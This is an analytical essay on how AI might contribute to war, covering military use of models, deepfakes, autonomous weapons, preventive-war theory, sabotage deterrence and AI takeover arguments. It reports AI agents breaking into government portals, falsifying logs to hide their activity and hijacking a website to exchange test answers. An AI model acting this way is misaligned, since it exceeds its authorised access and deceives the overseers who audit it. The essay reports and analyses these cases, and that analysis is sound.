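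Some military use of language models is publicly known. Rivera and colleagues cite a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. An Air Force colonel on the project said the military could deploy the technology "in the very near term". In December 2025 the department announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to AI tools. On 4 March 2026, five days after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, The Washington Post reported that the company's model Claude was central to the US campaign in Iran. None of this shows that any government has asked a model whether to start a war or use a nuclear weapon.

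A model's advice can still influence a decision that formally belongs to a human. Rivera and colleagues argue that officials with more information than they can read may come to rely on a model and carry out its proposals with little thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge. A leader with only minutes to respond to a missile warning would be especially prone to this. But officials usually hear from several advisers, and a model that recommended a nuclear threat might lose their trust. The wargames don't show which is more likely, because none of them had a human make a decision after receiving a model's advice.

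A more ordinary risk is that an aide could exploit a model's inconsistent answers. If a model recommends a nuclear option 15% of the time on some question, an aide who asks five times has a 56% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. An aide who already favoured a nuclear threat could present that answer alone as the model's independent judgment. Officials could guard against this by requiring staff to ask each question many times, with different wordings, and to report all the answers.

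## Could false information, cyber intrusions or autonomous weapons start a war?

Players in a wargame can usually trust what the umpire tells them about the crisis, but leaders in a real crisis may be reacting to a forged video, an unexplained intrusion into their computers, or a machine that fired by mistake. Any of these would start a war only if people treated it as an attack or a reason to attack, and they have several chances not to.

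### Forged videos and false reports

Musk's hypothetical relied on forgeries that fooled officials. A forgery could also lead to war if enough of the public believed it and pressed their government to act. Either way, it has to take effect before anyone corrects it. The supposed speaker can deny it, and a leader can call the other government or wait a day before responding.

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a fake video of President Zelensky on a Ukrainian television channel's website. In it, he seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their weapons. The video spread on Facebook, Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte. It was crude, with a head that did not fit the body, and Ukrainian officials had warned of such a video two weeks earlier. Zelensky posted a denial the same day, and Facebook removed the video. There are no reports of a Ukrainian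 unit surrendering because of it.

False reports reached a much larger audience during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the two sides exchanged fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. An AI-altered video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. It had about 700,000 views on X before fact-checkers exposed it, and several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. On the night of 8 May, Indian television channels falsely reported that the navy had attacked the port of Karachi and that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest. Port officials had denied the attack by the next morning.

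No public evidence links a military decision on either side to this material. Both governments had ordered strikes for other reasons, and Pakistan's commanders knew whether their port was burning and how many jets they had. Senior officers of the two armies could also phone each other, as they did on 10 May to arrange the ceasefire. But the false reports may have made the fighting harder to stop. Some Indian viewers had heard that victory was close, and after the ceasefire India's foreign secretary received so much abuse online that he locked his X account. False material also misled officials. Five days after the fighting ended, Pakistan's foreign minister praised the air force in the Senate by citing a British newspaper's front page that turned out to be fake.

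Older cases show that false information can prompt a government to act. On 4 August 1964, US warships reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats that almost certainly never happened. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and three days later Congress authorised him to use force in Vietnam. The report was a mistake rather than a fabrication, and Johnson's officials had already drafted a request for such authority. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister believed a fabricated news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false, and the dispute did not escalate.

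Forgeries therefore seem most dangerous when leaders already want a reason to fight, but such leaders can usually find one without a forgery. In February 2022, US officials said that Russia was preparing a staged video as a pretext for invading Ukraine, and Russia invaded three weeks later without the video.

### AI agents in government systems

A forger wants to deceive someone, but the OpenAI agents that entered or probed Australian and US government systems in 2026 seem to have been looking for answers to research questions.

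In June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. It lacked some of the safeguards that public models have. It broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved some non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents that a minister tabled in parliament:

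- On 19 June, Australian time, the agent entered the portal. The government did not notice.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of test and training runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a government address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the message the following afternoon.
- On 15 September, the agency that runs Medicare confirmed that the weakness existed.
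- The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email, and three months after it happened.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York a few days later. He called it "obviously unacceptable" and said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the portal held statistics, not patients' records. The government dealt with the intrusion as a failure by a company. It set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation. It considered whether anyone had committed a crime and whether to involve the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The breach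 strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government wants to introduce in 2027.

US officials reacted even more mildly to similar news. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unintended ways on federal websites over the summer. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* lists the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The SEC said the agents had not reached any non-public information, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. OpenAI paused training of its latest models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

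Although the Australian incident was small, CNN wrongly described it as a hack of "the country's national healthcare database". When tensions between two hostile states are high, an error like that could shape the first public reaction.

### If the portal had belonged to a rival

For an intrusion to lead to war, the affected state must notice it, blame a particular government, judge it serious enough for a military response, and still think so after the accused government has replied. Australia barely got past noticing the intrusion. By the time its officials knew, OpenAI had admitted it and offered technical help. OpenAI is also based in the United States, an Australian ally.

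Suppose the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, and the ministry had detected it that night. Chinese investigators would have traced it to an American company that also works for the US military. The US government would have truthfully denied involvement, but it would have had no evidence to support this, because OpenAI did not find the incident until August. Even a quick search might not have settled whether the US government was involved. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

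China's response to one incident offers some evidence of how rivals behave. OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' website and used it to exchange answers to their test tasks. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, a report in Chinese state media, China's Ministry of State Security published an article that treated this as a failure of AI safety and complained that companies had been slow to disclose it. But the website was not Chinese, which made it easier for the ministry to stay detached.

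Taiwan is a harder test because China claims the island and regularly holds military drills near it. In July 2026, hackers used AI agents against Taiwanese government agencies. Dream, an Israeli security company, reported that agents had taken passwords and personnel records from an Asian government and searched its nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* reports that the government responded by warning agencies, issuing new guidelines and increasing monitoring. The ministry in charge said the attacks came from overseas but did not name China.

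Taiwan's restraint is less surprising given that its security service counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025. Intrusions are too frequent for a government to treat each one as a reason for war. Taiwan is also much weaker than China and has strong reasons to avoid a fight, so a stronger state might respond differently. Still, states have spied on one another's computers for decades, and no known war has started because of it. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that agents that can run whole cyber operations will intensify competition between states by making attacks cheaper, but that states will still want to avoid undue escalation.

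Whether an AI intrusion could start a war probably depends more on the target than on the technology. An agent that copies health statistics is a nuisance. If the same agent turned up in a network that carries nuclear launch orders, the network's owner could not easily tell whether it had got in by accident, was spying or was preparing to disable the network before an attack. Waiting to find out would seem much riskier during a crisis. A government's agents are more likely than a company's research tool to enter such a network, because they are designed to break into foreign systems. Just Security calls the 2026 incidents warning shots and argues that the stakes would be much higher if a government lost control of agents it had sent against real targets.

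In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about what the channel would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely trigger for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected both sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

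An intrusion like the one in Australia would lead to an alert under Triolo's standard but not under Chan's. Even under Triolo's, the alert would come only after the company had told its own government. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents. The channel would be most useful if the affected state could also use it to ask a question and the other side could get an answer from its companies within hours.

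### Flash wars

Autonomous weapons could begin the fighting themselves, whereas forgeries and intrusions can lead to war only through human decisions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre defines an autonomous weapon as one that decides for itself whom to kill on the battlefield. He compares the danger to the flash crash of 2010, when automated traders drove prices down by reacting to one another's orders.

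A "flash war" would follow a similar sequence. Two hostile states station autonomous weapons close together, perhaps at sea. One machine mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and fires. A machine on the other side returns fire within seconds, as its rules allow, and passes the target to others in its network. Those machines also attack, and the first side's machines respond to the larger attack. Commanders learn what has happened only after both sides have lost ships or aircraft. Each side's programmers may have written sensible rules for self-defence without knowing the other side's rules.

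A flash war would be worse than a flash crash in two respects. In an article excerpted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018), Scharre notes that regulators can halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but that battlefields have no such safeguard. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades of May 2010, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

Other differences make fighting between autonomous weapons less likely to spread than a crash in automated trading. Automated traders can respond to one another within fractions of a second because a trade requires only a message. A drone has to fly to its target, and a ship that has fired its missiles must return to port for more. Fighting between autonomous weapons would therefore tend to die down within minutes or hours unless people sent reinforcements. Trading programs also interact all day, whereas the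 weapons of hostile states are seldom within range of each other in peacetime.

After a clash, governments can still decide against war. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump approved air strikes and then cancelled them, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Fighting that destroyed only machines might be easier to stop for the same reason, although leaders might take more risks with machines than with crews. Mistakes that kill many people do not always lead to escalation either. In July 1988, a US cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq two weeks later.

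These examples involved human commanders, who had time to think after the first shot. In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. This is modest evidence because the players were people imagining such systems, but it supports the early part of Scharre's sequence.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military circuit breaker that would automatically restrict what AI systems may do once fighting passes a set level of intensity. A state could build this into its own weapons without anyone else's consent. But the enemy's weapons would keep firing, and an enemy that learned the threshold could push the fighting just past it to trigger the restriction. A commander who expected the restriction might also attack early, much as Chinese investors sold before the trading halts of January 2016. The proposal would work much better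 if both states adopted the same limits and could verify each other's compliance. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez that he considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, given the military incentives to build them, and has more hope for circuit breakers of this kind.

### September 1983

The best-known case of a machine wrongly reporting an attack occurred just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. US-Soviet relations were very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

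Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellites. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing. Investigators eventually concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

Petrov certainly made nuclear war less likely that night, but it is less clear that he prevented one, as people often say. He could not launch anything himself, and officers above him would have had to believe a report of an attack before it reached the Soviet leadership. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither superpower would have used nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single warning system. Russia has an interest in claiming this, but the radar would in fact have contradicted the satellites before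 any missile was due to land.

The false alarm supports both sides of the argument. A computer system produced convincing evidence of a nonexistent attack when Soviet leaders were ready to believe in one. But several people and a second type of sensor stood between that evidence and a launch. Petrov also asked whether an American attack with five missiles made sense, whereas a system that passed the alarm on automatically would have just reported five missiles.

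### How often states strike first out of fear

A war started by a false alarm would be a pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be attacked very soon. This differs from a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter identified three pre-emptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967, which began with an Israeli attack on Egypt.

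That is about 4% of the wars, or one every 55 years. The exact count depends on judgments about motive. Many historians think that German leaders in 1914 were at least as worried about Russia's growing strength in later years, which would make that war partly preventive. The list also includes one of the deadliest wars in history, so the low count is only partly reassuring. Nor does the figure measure how likely a frightened state is to attack. Estimating that would require counting all the crises in which a state expected an attack and held back, as Israel did on the morning of 6 October 1973, partly to keep American support.

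Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains why preemptive wars should be rare. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. If striking first brings no advantage, each expects $0.5 \times 100 - 10 = 40$ from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each at least 40. If the side that strikes first wins 55% of the time, each expects 45 from attacking first, and both prefer peace only if each gets at least 45. At 60%, only an equal split satisfies both, and above 60% no division does.

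The advantage of striking first can start a war by itself only if it exceeds the losses from fighting, which rarely happens when those losses are very large. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of acceptable deals and can contribute to wars that begin for other reasons. Autonomous weapons or cyberattacks could increase the advantage if they let a first strike disable most of the other side's forces, but might reduce it if they made those forces more numerous and harder to find.

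### Whether the record still applies

Those who expect AI to make war more likely reply that past restraint depended on time. Kennedy's advisers argued for days before they settled on a blockade, and even Petrov had minutes. According to Semafor, leading Chinese researchers have warned that AI is speeding up decisions and has "reduced the scope for diplomacy". Competition could push governments to decide even faster. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how the United States would respond to a rival whose autonomous weapons made faster but worse decisions.

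Having less time to check warnings could let many more false alarms through. Suppose a warning system produces 100 false alarms a year, and three people check each one in turn, each recognising nine out of ten as false. If their errors are independent, one false alarm gets past all three about every ten years. If there is time for only one person to check, about ten get through every year. If all three consulted the same adviser, they would tend to make the same mistakes, which would have a similar effect even when they had plenty of time.

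However, AI could also give people more time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target whether or not either side uses AI, and software that compared satellite and radar data in seconds would leave more of those minutes for a decision. It might also expose a forgery or identify a stray agent before a leader had to respond. The record of restraint offers little reassurance where governments let machines fire without waiting for a person. Nuclear-armed states' pledges of human control cover nuclear weapons, but not the drones and ships that might fire the first shots.

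## Could fear of a rival's AI lead a state to attack first?

A state may attack first even if it reads every warning correctly and knows that its rival has no plan to fight. In a preventive war, a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. AI could give a state this reason to attack if a rival seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Why a promise may not be enough

War is destructive, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer to divide what they are disputing. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave several reasons why rational states fight anyway. One is that states hide or exaggerate their strength, and so disagree about who would win.

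The commitment problem can also lead a state to attack first. A rising state can promise to keep sharing once it is stronger, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise. Fearon argues that this problem, not the growth in power itself, causes preventive wars, because rivals would have no need to attack a rising state that could bind itself.

Robert Powell (2006), another political scientist, found the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks by a state that would gain from striking first, and in disputes over something that affects the two sides' future strength. Advanced AI chips are an example of the second. The United States could sell them to China to improve relations, but the chips would make China stronger in the next negotiation. Powell also warned against using "commitment problem" as a catch-all label. No state can bind itself completely, yet most states are at peace,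 so the term explains a war only if it comes with a specific mechanism.

### An example with two periods

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who gets both prizes, and fighting it reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.2. If that state has a 70% chance of winning that war, its expected payoff from fighting is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.2 = 1.2$.

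If the two states stay at peace, the declining state can get at most the whole prize in the first period. In the second period, the rising state only has to offer what the declining state could then expect from fighting.

- If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 5%, a later war would be worth less than nothing to it ($0.05 - 0.2$), so the rising state need not offer anything. Peace is worth at most 1.0, and the declining state attacks.
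- If its chance will fall only to 50%, a later war would be worth $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. Peace can then offer up to 1.3, and the declining state does not attack.

Let $p$ be the chance of winning today, $q$ the chance of winning later and $c$ the cost of war. The declining state attacks if

$$2p - c > 1 + \max(0,\, q - c), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad 2p - 1 > \max(q,\, c).$$

With $p = 0.7$, the left side is 0.4. The state attacks only if its later chance of winning is below 40% and its losses from war are below 0.4. The loss from a nuclear war might be 1, the value of a whole period's prize. Fighting would then be worth only 0.4, and the state would accept a peaceful division even if it expected nothing later.

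Under this rule, a state with no better than an even chance of winning never attacks. But Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, even though its leaders doubted that they could win a long war. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, and Japan had reserves for about two years. The example rules out such an attack because it assumes that the rising state would give up the entire first prize to keep the peace. The United States would not concede nearly that much. The less a rising state offers, the weaker its rival can be and still choose to attack.

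### Does the example fit AI?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. It claims that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. For such a war to start, the state falling behind must be able to see its rival's lead, expect that lead to be decisive, and have some way of stopping the rival by force.

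A state can see only part of a rival's lead in AI. The data centres that train frontier models are large enough to show up on satellite images, and anyone can test a model once it is on sale. Unreleased models and new training methods are much harder to detect. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both Beijing and Washington. But Anthropic had announced that model itself, and a developer that feared an attack would have good reason not to announce one.

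China shows little sign of expecting a decisive American lead. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to US export controls, according to four people who attended. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The gap between Chinese and American models is still small, and a state that expects to catch up has good reason to wait. But governments can change their minds quickly. The Trump administration showed little interest in AI talks with China until Mythos appeared, then reversed its position within weeks.

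Doubt about whether a lead would be decisive makes an attack less likely. Suppose that, in the example, the declining state's chance of winning will either fall to 5% or stay at 70%. Peace is worth at most 1.0 to the state if its chance falls and 1.5 if it does not, so it should attack only if it thinks the fall is more than 60% likely.

Force also probably could not stop a lead for long. An attacker could destroy a data centre, but copies of the model and the knowledge of how to train it would survive elsewhere. The United States has several leading developers that often overtake one another, so destroying one company's computers might set the country back by only a few weeks. If the rival in the example recovered before the second period, the attacker would gain $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$ today and nothing afterwards, which is worse than peace. TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan would take far longer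 to replace, but their loss would badly damage the world economy, including China's.

On present evidence, rivals can only partly observe a lead, China does not seem to think the American lead will be decisive, and an attack would probably delay the leader only briefly. Because either country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, the cost of openly attacking it is also closer to 1 than to 0.2.

These conditions could change if AI began to automate research and the gap widened. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's hope that his proposed deal with China would avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects. But the deal depends on an American promise not to interfere, the kind of promise that Fearon thought a state could not rely on. Once the United States could easily disable China's defences, only American restraint would keep the deal in force. Before that point,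 China would have more bargaining power and more reason to attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, three Americans proposed using the fear of such attacks to keep the peace: Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

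Under MAIM, a state that tried to get superintelligence for itself would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. They would do so because the state could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and the system could threaten everyone if the state lost control.

Rivals might begin by secretly degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation that also includes tampering with models and destroying the chip supply chain. It notes that the threat alone could deter states from pursuing provocative projects, so the attacks might never have to be carried out.

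Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest that states could keep the arrangement stable by telling one another in advance how they might escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside the centres.

A state would lose much less from sabotaging a rival than from going to war, so it might use sabotage where it would never start a war. This makes a threat of sabotage more believable than a threat of war, but it also makes an attack more likely. Whether the world would be safer depends on whether the victim would respond to sabotage with something worse.

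Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that MAD has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while AI progress has no such obvious moment. Developers train slightly larger models and hand over slightly more of the research, and at each step a rival could either wait for the next one or attack too early. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the established conditions for stable deterrence. These include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it.

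AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on how much states can see of one another's AI progress. A state cannot deter a project it does not know about. It might also mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance and attack it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns of escalation if developers protect their systems so well that covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Developers already have good reasons to improve their security, since criminals and spies want to steal their models. However, the paper also argues that mutual deterrence has an advantage over a race, because it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up.

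Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, so governments should make them more predictable. The original proposal also partly answers the critics. It suggests that advance warnings about escalation could set a red line, and that openness about data centres would help rivals judge one another's progress.

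This argument gives better reason to expect that states will threaten each other's projects than that the threats will keep the peace. States could make such threats and still disagree about what counts as a provocation. Openness is also risky, because a rival would learn which buildings to hit from the same information that reassures it. Governments might accept that risk if they expected inspections to lead to an agreement on limits, but they would be much less willing if they expected an attack.

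### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No state is known to have bombed a rival's data centre to stop it from developing superintelligence. Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent, since they too could bring a large and lasting change in military power.

| Programme | Possible attacker | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–1949 | United States | No attack | First nuclear test in 1949 |
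| China, 1963–1964 | United States | No attack | First nuclear test in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Bombed a reactor | A larger, secret programme |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | No attack | A deal froze plutonium production; first nuclear test in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Bombed a reactor | No military retaliation |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Bombed several sites | Twelve days of war |

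In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not strike back. But it then put far more money and people into a secret weapons programme, which continued until the Gulf War of 1991. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to build one.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders, and the United States bombed three sites nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear programme back by one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who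 could no longer verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026, the United States was fighting Iran again.

The loss of inspections matters for MAIM because deterrence depends on states seeing one another's progress. A government whose data centre had just exploded would probably hide the next one. Its rivals would then know less about its progress and might have to assume the worst.

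The United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. In the example, this corresponds to a small expected fall in $q$. In the North Korean crisis of 1994, the main obstacle to an attack was the cost, $c$. The Pentagon estimated that a war could cause more than half a million American and South Korean military casualties in its first three months, and the United States and North Korea negotiated instead.

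None of the three countries bombed had nuclear weapons, and Iraq and Syria could do little in return. An attack by the United States or China on the other's AI projects would be far more dangerous for the attacker, so the cases of restraint are the better guide, though an imperfect one. A few nuclear weapons mainly protect their owner from attack, whereas supporters of MAIM fear an AI lead that would let one state disarm all the others. The United States could tolerate a nuclear-armed China, but a government might take more risks if it expected to become defenceless.

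### The US-China AI channel

After Mythos appeared, American officials revived the idea of an emergency line to Beijing for AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had discussed AI in their trade talks for the first time. The next day, the White House announced a regular dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

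It is unclear whether that exchange took place. In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the governments had not announced a date or said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert.

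Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also gave a narrower version in the same interview, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The narrower version might not cover a small clash between autonomous weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

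Days before the summit, though, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. Such restrictions can slow a rival without force, so they may make an attack seem less necessary to the country that imposes them. But the country they target may see more reason to attack, as Japan did after the oil embargo.

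Military contacts have made more visible progress. Defence officials from both countries discussed crisis communications on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They are also working, slowly, on a memorandum about preventing accidents.

An incident channel could help if one side mistook an accident for an attack. Suppose a fire destroyed an American data centre during a tense period. American officials could ask Beijing whether it was responsible, and a quick denial might gain time for an investigation. But a state that had sabotaged the data centre would deny it too, so the denial would prove little without other evidence.

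The channel helps even less with the commitment problem, because two states can understand each other perfectly and still know that one of them will soon be much stronger. To reduce the danger, they would need limits that each could check, such as a cap on the size of training runs, or some lasting guarantee that the weaker state could still defend itself. Shared testing methods might eventually help them verify such limits, but neither government has publicly agreed to any.

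On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" or regime change there. Chinese officials may well believe him, but he was describing current policy. If China started a preventive war, it would be out of fear of what a much stronger United States might do under later leaders.

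## How likely are these routes to end in large-scale harm?

Several uncertain steps would have to happen before market manipulation, a coup or a preventive war caused large-scale harm or gave anyone lasting power. People who agree about each step can still disagree about the overall risk because they combine the steps differently.

### Many steps or many routes

Critics object that every extra step makes a scenario less likely. If each of the five steps in Musk's hypothetical has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is still only about 33%, so the whole scenario can be unlikely even if every step is likely.

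Detail tends to hide this, because it makes a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although its scenario could happen only if the first group's did too.

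Defenders reply that harm could come by many routes. If three independent routes each have a 3% chance of leading to harm, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.97^3$, or about 9%. A plotter may also have more than one way to complete each step. With two independent ways that each work half the time, the chance of completing a step rises to 75%, and the chance of completing all five steps rises to 24%.

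A capable adversary would also choose the best route, but this helps only if it can tell beforehand which route will work or can try again after a failure. An AI system that had to commit to one route with a 3% chance of success would still have only that chance, however many other routes existed, and a failed attempt might prompt governments to close the others. This argument applies mainly to coups and AI takeovers, because nobody chooses a route in a flash crash or an accidental war.

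### Shared causes

Both calculations can be far off when the same conditions affect several steps or routes. Suppose that in half of all possible futures governments are too weak to respond, and each of the five steps has a 90% chance. In the other half they respond well, and each step has a 10% chance. The average for each step is still 50%, but all five happen in 59% of the futures with weak governments and almost never in the rest. The overall chance is therefore about 30%, roughly ten times the critics' figure. Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. In this example, the success of the first step is evidence that governments are weak, which raises the chance of the second from 50% to 82%.

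Routes that share causes tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose each of three routes has a 60% chance of success in one of 20 equally likely futures and no chance in the others. Each route then has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is under 5%, compared with about 9% if the routes were independent.

There are many candidates for such causes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists five "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe: races between competitors, accidents, corporate indifference, failures of coordination and unpredictability. For instance, a race between two countries could lead each to automate its weapons too early and to tolerate a dominant AI company at home.

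One event can also make the next less likely. For example, a forgery that nearly started a war would make governments warier of forgeries. Nobody has measured how strongly the steps and routes depend on one another, so the 3% and the 9% only illustrate the arithmetic.

### The stronger chess player

Some defenders think asking for a specific scenario is a mistake. An amateur who plays the world chess champion can be almost sure of losing without predicting the champion's moves. Anyone who could predict them all would play as well as the champion. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this comparison for many years. On this view, people's failure to describe how a far more capable AI would take power is weak evidence about whether it could.

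The amateur has good evidence for expecting to lose. Chess ratings summarise many past games, and a player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 800 points, roughly the gap between a good club player and a strong grandmaster, gives 99%. No comparable record exists of AI systems competing with governments for control of a country. Chess players also start with equal forces and can see the whole board. An AI system would start with few resources of its own, and neither side would know everything about the other, so skill might count for less.

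The argument is also hard to test, because if a critic shows that one route is blocked, a defender can answer that a cleverer system would find another. Defenders can reduce this problem by predicting the results of narrower contests, such as attempts to break into a well-defended network. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent that found a profitable market manipulation nobody had described to it. This modestly supports the defenders' case, though the researchers had built a market in which such a manipulation was possible.

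### AI as normal technology

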